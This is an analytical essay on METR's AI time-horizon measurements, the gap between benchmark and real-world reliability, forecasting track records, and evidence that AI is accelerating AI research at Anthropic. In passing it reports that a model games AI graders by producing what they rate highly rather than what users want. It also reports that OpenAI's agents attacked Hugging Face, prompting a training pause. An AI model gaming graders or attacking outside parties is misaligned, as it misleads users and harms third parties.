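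Witkin objects to the whole exercise in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circle and that its tasks are too unlike real work to tell us much. METR listed many of the differences itself. Its tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. In the earlier billing example, METR's version might specify the correct rounding rule and provide a test for it. At work, an agent might have to ask the finance department for the rule, and a wrong invoice could already have gone to a customer.

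Witkin's criticism applies most strongly to the claim that a horizon of 12 hours proves a model can replace a person for a day and a half. It applies less to comparisons between models. The models all attempt the same tasks, so a biased sample of people can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 solves so many more of them than GPT-4.

### From 50% to 80% reliability

Few engineers would accept an agent that fails half the time, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. A simple model gives an idea of how much shorter these should be. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Each additional h of work then halves its chance of success, which gives

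P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

For an 80% chance, t has to be h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

The measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would give. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts Claude Mythos Preview's at 4 hours, and other accounts put it at 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 50% horizon on METR's old tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would therefore give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

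A logistic curve through both of Opus 4.5's measured points can be compared with the constant failure rate at other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 h 12 min | 84% | 69% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

The model does worse than expected on short tasks and better on long ones. This suggests that its failures aren't mainly random slips that build up over time. Some short tasks probably require something the model can't do, while some long ones consist of many steps it does well. If so, an engineer can't make an agent reliable just by splitting a big job into small ones, because one of them may be the kind of task the agent usually fails at.

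### METR's update of November 2026

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It presents evidence on publicly available models and on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the full title, these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks with automatic checks. Press reports put the longest horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates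 for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used a different method to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He converted Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results into task lengths. His result agrees with the estimate of a working week, but it is only partly independent because the conversion relies on METR's earlier time horizons.

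Horizons this long are hard to check against people. Paying five engineers $120 an hour to do one 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and some of them might not finish. METR therefore has to estimate the length of many long tasks.

The new judgement tasks are a larger change to the method. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

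However, the models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to pass without measuring anything METR needs to know.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

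### Naam's objection

Naam argues that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own staff give them. He calculates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

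Naam compares these with the horizons METR's chart predicts for models with the same overall benchmark scores. The predictions are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast from the AI Futures Project, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either METR's trend or the scenario predicted.

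OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for two groups of longer tasks. The table also shows the horizon that METR's logistic formula would give for each group, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, calculated | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
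| 80% horizon, calculated | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These rough figures support Naam on the size of the gap but only partly on growth. The 80% horizon barely increased, as he says, but the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's recent trend on benchmark tasks, but not drastically.

The calculated 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in success rates, because both groups of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes. If success on the longest tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the formula would give 28 minutes. Naam used more detailed data, so his estimate should be steadier. Even so, the 80% horizon alone does not show that agents became almost three times as likely to complete a task of four to eight hours.

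### Whether the two kinds of data are comparable

The lengths aren't quite comparable. METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and had estimated that an expert in the task's field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert's speed, a 16-minute task could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about threefold. The evidence doesn't allow a larger adjustment, so some of the gap would remain.

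METR and OpenAI also count success differently. METR scores its original tasks automatically, while OpenAI estimates whether an agent completed a real task on its own. An agent that does nine-tenths of a job and then needs one hint presumably counts as a failure, though it may have saved its user hours. Conversely, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

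METR's earlier study of SWE-bench patches shows how much the standard for success matters. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If they rejected the same share of a model's passing work at every task length, the model could not succeed on 80% of even one-minute tasks by their standard, so it would have no 80% horizon.

Failures unrelated to task length have a similar effect. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and β equal to 1 has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours. If 10% of its requests are impossible for reasons such as a broken tool, it has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon falls to 75 minutes. If 15% are impossible, it falls to 37.5 minutes. Naam says that his allowance for such requests doesn't change his main conclusions, but the example shows why 80% horizons from real work are much more fragile than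 those from a carefully checked set of tasks.

The mix of tasks in OpenAI's figures also changes over time. METR gives each new model the same suite, but OpenAI's researchers choose which jobs to give agents and may try harder ones as agents improve. The median researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October at public prices, 62% more than in September, so habits were changing fast. The success rates would understate the improvement if the new jobs were harder, but overstate it if researchers had mainly learned which jobs to avoid giving to agents. OpenAI's figures don't show which effect was larger.

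An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, though, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

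METR and the AI 2027 forecasters had both warned that benchmark lengths would overstate performance in real work, as Naam acknowledges. OpenAI says that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret this. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the gap comes from the agents rather than from the way each group defines length and success. METR could test this by having its own engineers time a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks and judge the agents' results. Until someone does this, Naam's figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't carry over to real work, but weak evidence that the true figure is 16 minutes.

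### Differences between fields that a computer can check

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

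Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's trend since 2023. The agreement shows that METR's result doesn't depend on a few peculiar tasks, but not that the trend applies to ordinary work, because the index also consists of benchmarks.

A single number also hides differences between fields. Epoch's separate indices reportedly put GPT-6 Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A computer can check answers in both fields, so automatic checking alone doesn't determine how good a model becomes. The developers' choice of training problems and how much of a task the checks cover probably matter too. Astra has solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where each problem is a question with one final answer,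 a format that large software projects rarely fit.

The differences are even wider within the work of one company. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An agent monitoring a run mostly has to read numbers and report anything odd, while code for serving models has to run fast and work with a large existing system. OpenAI's overall rate for tasks of a given length can hide such differences.

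### What carries over to work without a checker

Reinforcement learning is much harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes months to see. A company that wants to train a model to choose good research directions may have to wait a year to find out whether a choice was good. Progress on such work therefore depends largely on whether skills from mathematics and code carry over to it.

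METR's evaluation-design task is the most direct evidence that some skill carries over from training on mathematics and code to work that can't be checked automatically. No automatic check can score a design, yet models went from clearly below the bar to borderline in about a year. But companies also train models on human preferences and on written work by experts, so the improvement may not come from mathematics and code at all. The earlier experiment, in which training on puzzles improved a small model's contest mathematics, doesn't show this kind of carryover, because a computer can check both the puzzles and the mathematics.

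OpenAI's data also suggest that agents aren't always better at work that is easier to check. According to TechRadar, they succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical tasks between August and October, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, even though software is the easiest of the three to test. But the communication tasks may have been shorter or simpler, and a summary that looks fine to a reader can count as a success when a program with as many mistakes would crash. OpenAI's researchers still listed research judgement and planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses.

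GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score so far on TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure taste in choosing experiments. One OpenAI employee took the result as a sign that taste won't hold back the automation of research. thezvi is more doubtful, because the benchmark may mostly test how well a model designs an experiment after someone has chosen the question, critics have found serious problems with it, and answers may have leaked into the model's training. thezvi also describes Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user wanted. If so, a high score from an AI grader is poor evidence of judgement. Human graders are less exposed to this problem, which is one reason to give METR's result more weight than TasteVal's.

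METR's results therefore give some reason to think that judgement is improving, but no estimate of how fast. Two ratings a year apart can't establish a doubling time, and a rating of "borderline" can't be plotted as a task length. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but notes that the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify.

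Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A computer can score thousands of coding attempts overnight, but an expert may need hours to judge one proposed evaluation. Another expert may then disagree, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their own projects had already merged. A study of research ideas would probably need several judges for each idea, with human ideas mixed in for comparison, and researchers would have to repeat it for every new generation of models.

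## What the record implies for forecasts of AI capability

If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, it is easy to calculate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. Many past forecasts about AI in code and mathematics can now be checked against what happened, and their accuracy gives some idea of how far to trust new ones.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

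Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and specialists gave an 8.6% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in July 2025.

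Scores on FrontierMath also rose quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that the best score had gone from about 10% to about 25% since January. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest tier.

FRI's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says forecasters still put the date at 2035 a week before the announcement.

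Tao's forecast of how many problems AI would solve was much more accurate. In 2025 he predicted that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve many at once, including a few famous ones, according to Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*. OpenAI's October release, with 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, looks a lot like what he predicted.

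When something forecasters gave a 10% chance happens, that is little evidence that the forecast was wrong, since such events should happen one time in ten. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because the same advance in training led to all of them. They are also a selective sample, because surprises get more coverage than conjectures that stayed open as forecasters expected.

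Forecasts about coding have more often been too optimistic. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's own figure was just over 80% in May 2026, eight months after that period ended. Developers in a JetBrains survey that summer attributed less than half of their code to agents alone.

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was about 75% in August and 80.9% the following February. Part of the shortfall was due to flawed tasks in the benchmark, which OpenAI later identified and which made 85% hard to reach through skill alone.

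According to Naam, AI 2027 also projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, while METR's latest figure is about a week. But AI 2027 may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. thezvi puts the speedup that METR measured at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate was about 2.

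AI has mostly passed well-defined tests sooner than forecasters expected, but has been slower than they expected to take over ordinary work. The sample is small, and there are exceptions, including SWE-bench. But the pattern fits the rest of the evidence on engineers' productivity, where large gains in writing code led to much smaller gains in finished software.

### Extending METR's trend

The extrapolation uses one formula:

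months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put AI's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 40 hours, or a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12), which is about 4.2 times as long, so the horizon has to double just over twice (log₂ 4.2 ≈ 2.1). That takes about 7 months at METR's latest rate and 14 months at the older rate of one doubling every 7 months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AI would complete half of all month-long tasks of METR's kind sometime between April and November 2027.

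The same method gave a very different answer in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and in METR's first published trend, horizons doubled every seven months. Extending that trend gave a horizon of under 7 hours by September 2026 and month-long tasks in mid-2029. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued at the time that the trend was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. This was a fair reading, but progress then sped up, and the horizon in September 2026 was about six times the extrapolated value. Part of the difference may come from METR's changes to its tasks.

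The calculation therefore depends first on the doubling time staying constant. METR's estimates for different periods range from 89 to 197 days. Toby Ord's argument about the rising cost of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Progress could also speed up if AI helps build better AI.

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the forecast is delayed by only one doubling. Naam makes the same point about his own, much larger gap between benchmarks and real work, since even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, or two years at the fast rate. But he argues that the real-world horizon is growing more slowly than the benchmark one, so the delay keeps getting longer.

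Running the formula from other starting points is the easiest way to see how much the answer depends on the reliability and the kind of task.

| Starting point | Current length | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| METR's tasks, 80% success (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 4 hours | 5.4 | 19 | 38 |
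| OpenAI's internal tasks, 50% success | 2 h 13 min | 6.2 | 22 | 44 |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, 80% success, by Naam's estimate | 16 minutes | 9.3 | 33 | 65 |

The number of months in the last row is nearly five times that in the first at either rate. The two rows for OpenAI also apply METR's doubling times to a different set of tasks, and the 80% figure for those tasks has barely grown since the spring. If growth stays that slow, none of the table's estimates in months will be right.

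The formula also depends on the assumption that a month-long task is like a week-long one, with more of the same work. Rebuilding a program from its documentation roughly fits that assumption. But an engineer who spends a month on a new billing system may notice in the third week that part of the plan was wrong, and then has to decide what to drop. If METR's suite includes few tasks of that kind, its trend can continue for years without showing when an agent could do the engineer's month of work.

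### How AI could speed up its own development

People build AI by writing code, running experiments and solving mathematical problems, all of which AI now does. A better model could therefore help build the next one sooner, which would help with the one after that. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, though many reserve the term for the extreme case, in which AI designs its successor without human help.

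Yudkowsky considers the Riemann proof a warning sign because he thinks the methods behind it should make AI good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. *Understanding AI* agrees that the proof resembles the mathematical work involved in making models more capable, but notes that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and code.

Even if AI speeds up research, progress need not keep accelerating, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that every time AI's capability doubles, research gets s times faster, but the next doubling takes d times as much work. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before.

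If s is 1.5 and d is 1.8, the ratio is 1.2. The doubling time would grow from 3.6 months to 4.3 and then 5.2, so progress would slow even though AI was helping throughout. If s is 2 and d is still 1.8, the ratio is 0.9, and the doubling time would shrink to 3.2 months, then 2.9, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months, which is impossible. A shortage of chips or some other limit would raise d or lower s first, but a great deal could change before it did.

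Economists have worked on fuller versions of this model. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR presented a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A measured speedup alone isn't enough to tell, because a company that gives every researcher a good coding agent might double its pace once and then stay at that pace.

The amount of code AI companies produce gives a rough idea of the speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) argued that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. In one common model, output rises by a factor of 8^β, where β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. That factor is about 2.8 if they spent half their time coding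 and 2 if they spent a third.

METR's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise, line for line, as the old code. This probably overstates the gain, because agents tend to write longer code for the same job. If half of the new code is padding, the eightfold increase becomes fourfold, and the gain with β at one half falls to 2.

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR got more direct evidence between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computation, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff on the project conclude that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the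 true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence of a speedup is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before. Other estimates of the speedup differ, partly because they measure different things.

| Speedup | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic's progress |
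| 1.7 times | Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | The index, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, November 2026 | The index, with the newest internal models |
| About 12 times | Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | How much more productive people felt with the best internal model |

According to Infobae, METR got 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

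The figure of 12 is a person's guess at their own output, and METR treats it as very weak evidence. Staff had reported about half as much a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. A year before, regular users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain, and a METR researcher whom wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong suspected that the numbers were inflated. If individuals report 12-fold gains while the company gains only twofold, either the guesses are far too high or most of the saved time is lost at a later stage. METR's first productivity trial and the studies of code review suggest that both happen.

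METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. But the estimate is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident only that Anthropic's training computation did not start growing faster.

Others give more weight to the other causes. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the rest came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. These views conflict with METR's less than they seem to, because inputs include staff and experiments as well as training computation, and an analysis of the whole year would reflect more of the early causes than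 METR's estimate for October does. But if spending explains most of the current speedup, these views and METR's can't both be right about AI's share.

The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index also consists of tasks that a computer can check, so the pace may have risen less on other work. But METR says that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated gains in new models' practical usefulness.

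Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that publishing what was driving the speedup would help others go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

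METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold and said that the public report understated the acceleration. These disagreements make it less likely that METR simply adopted its host's view.

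### Whether the acceleration will compound

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

Such a calculation can produce so short a time because it assumes that each step takes half as long as the one before. Anthropic made its last two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, in one year. If the pace doubles after each such step, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and all the later ones together another three months.

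This is the case where d/s is a half in the earlier model, and nobody has measured that ratio. The pace has doubled only once, which isn't enough to show when it will double again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, which gives Cotra some support. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it says it isn't confident in the latest one. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

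Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. As long as a person has to choose each experiment and judge the result, that person's time limits the speedup. Agents that could be trusted with those choices would remove this limit, but METR found in its tests that models are still weak at making them.

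Anthropic's safety policy, according to Cotra, sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when its overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in November that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. The evidence doesn't settle whether it has, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side of 2 and covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's definition covers overall progress.

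### Current forecasts and what they predict

The most widely quoted forecasts are about different events, and many use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which thezvi reports, is about the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest figures from FRI's surveys of a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters.

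| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | AI does nearly all of that research, "plausibly" | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, mathematics and video game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
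| FRI's superforecasters | AI beats a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| FRI's experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts since AI 2027. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to a month of work in eight or nine months. Naam says the project's leaders still expect an extremely fast takeoff fairly soon.

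Much of the gap between forecasts of 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. FRI requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that AI masters last. Second Thoughts requires only AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. A system that outperformed people in 95 occupations out of 100 would count as AGI for Second Thoughts but not for FRI. Someone could consistently expect AI to meet the Second Thoughts definition in 2029 and FRI's in 2050. The stronger Metaculus question also requires a robot, and progress in mathematics and coding does little to bring that closer.

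FRI's dates also come with a condition that reports often omit. Its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the median date without that condition would be later. FRI thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The panel answered in April and May, and the latest Metaculus figures are from July, so neither reflects the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs or METR's study. thezvi says the study moved many people towards earlier dates.

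Sceptics often disagree about what to count, too. In September, Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, *Expansión* reported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute either view, because Marcus can accept the proof and still say that AGI needs more, and LeCun's claim is about a method for reaching human-level intelligence. Showing that LeCun was wrong would take evidence from outside mathematics and code, such as a language model that learned an unfamiliar job as a new employee does.

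Naam and Todd consider similar work, AI research inside a company, but expect it to change at very different speeds. If agents at OpenAI could complete 80% of day-long tasks by late 2027, Naam would have been wrong about the pace. If they could still reach 80% only on tasks shorter than an hour, it would be hard to believe that AI was doing nearly all of the research anywhere.

### Money, chips and pauses

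Forecasts based on past trends also assume that companies can keep paying for more computation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that revenue helps pay for it. By his count, the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had reached $65 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold a year, as Todd says it had been, it would reach $6.5 trillion in two years. Revenue growth will therefore have to slow soon, even if AI keeps improving.

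Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly for AI, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Chips and power stations take time to build, so developers can't always buy computation when they want it. Because new abilities are expensive at first, AI may be able to do a month of an engineer's work a year or two before it is cheaper than the engineer.

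Companies can also choose to slow down. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training its most capable models, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei also called on the whole industry to slow down in September, and Anthropic has since postponed its next round of pre-training from November to January.

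If nothing else changes, a pause delays the forecast date by about its own length. Two weeks is an eighth of a doubling at METR's latest rate, and Anthropic's two months is just over half of one. Both are small compared with the difference between 7 months and 14 in the simplest version of the extrapolation. A year-long pause would matter far more, but no major developer has announced one, and researchers who can't train new models can still use existing ones to prepare the next.
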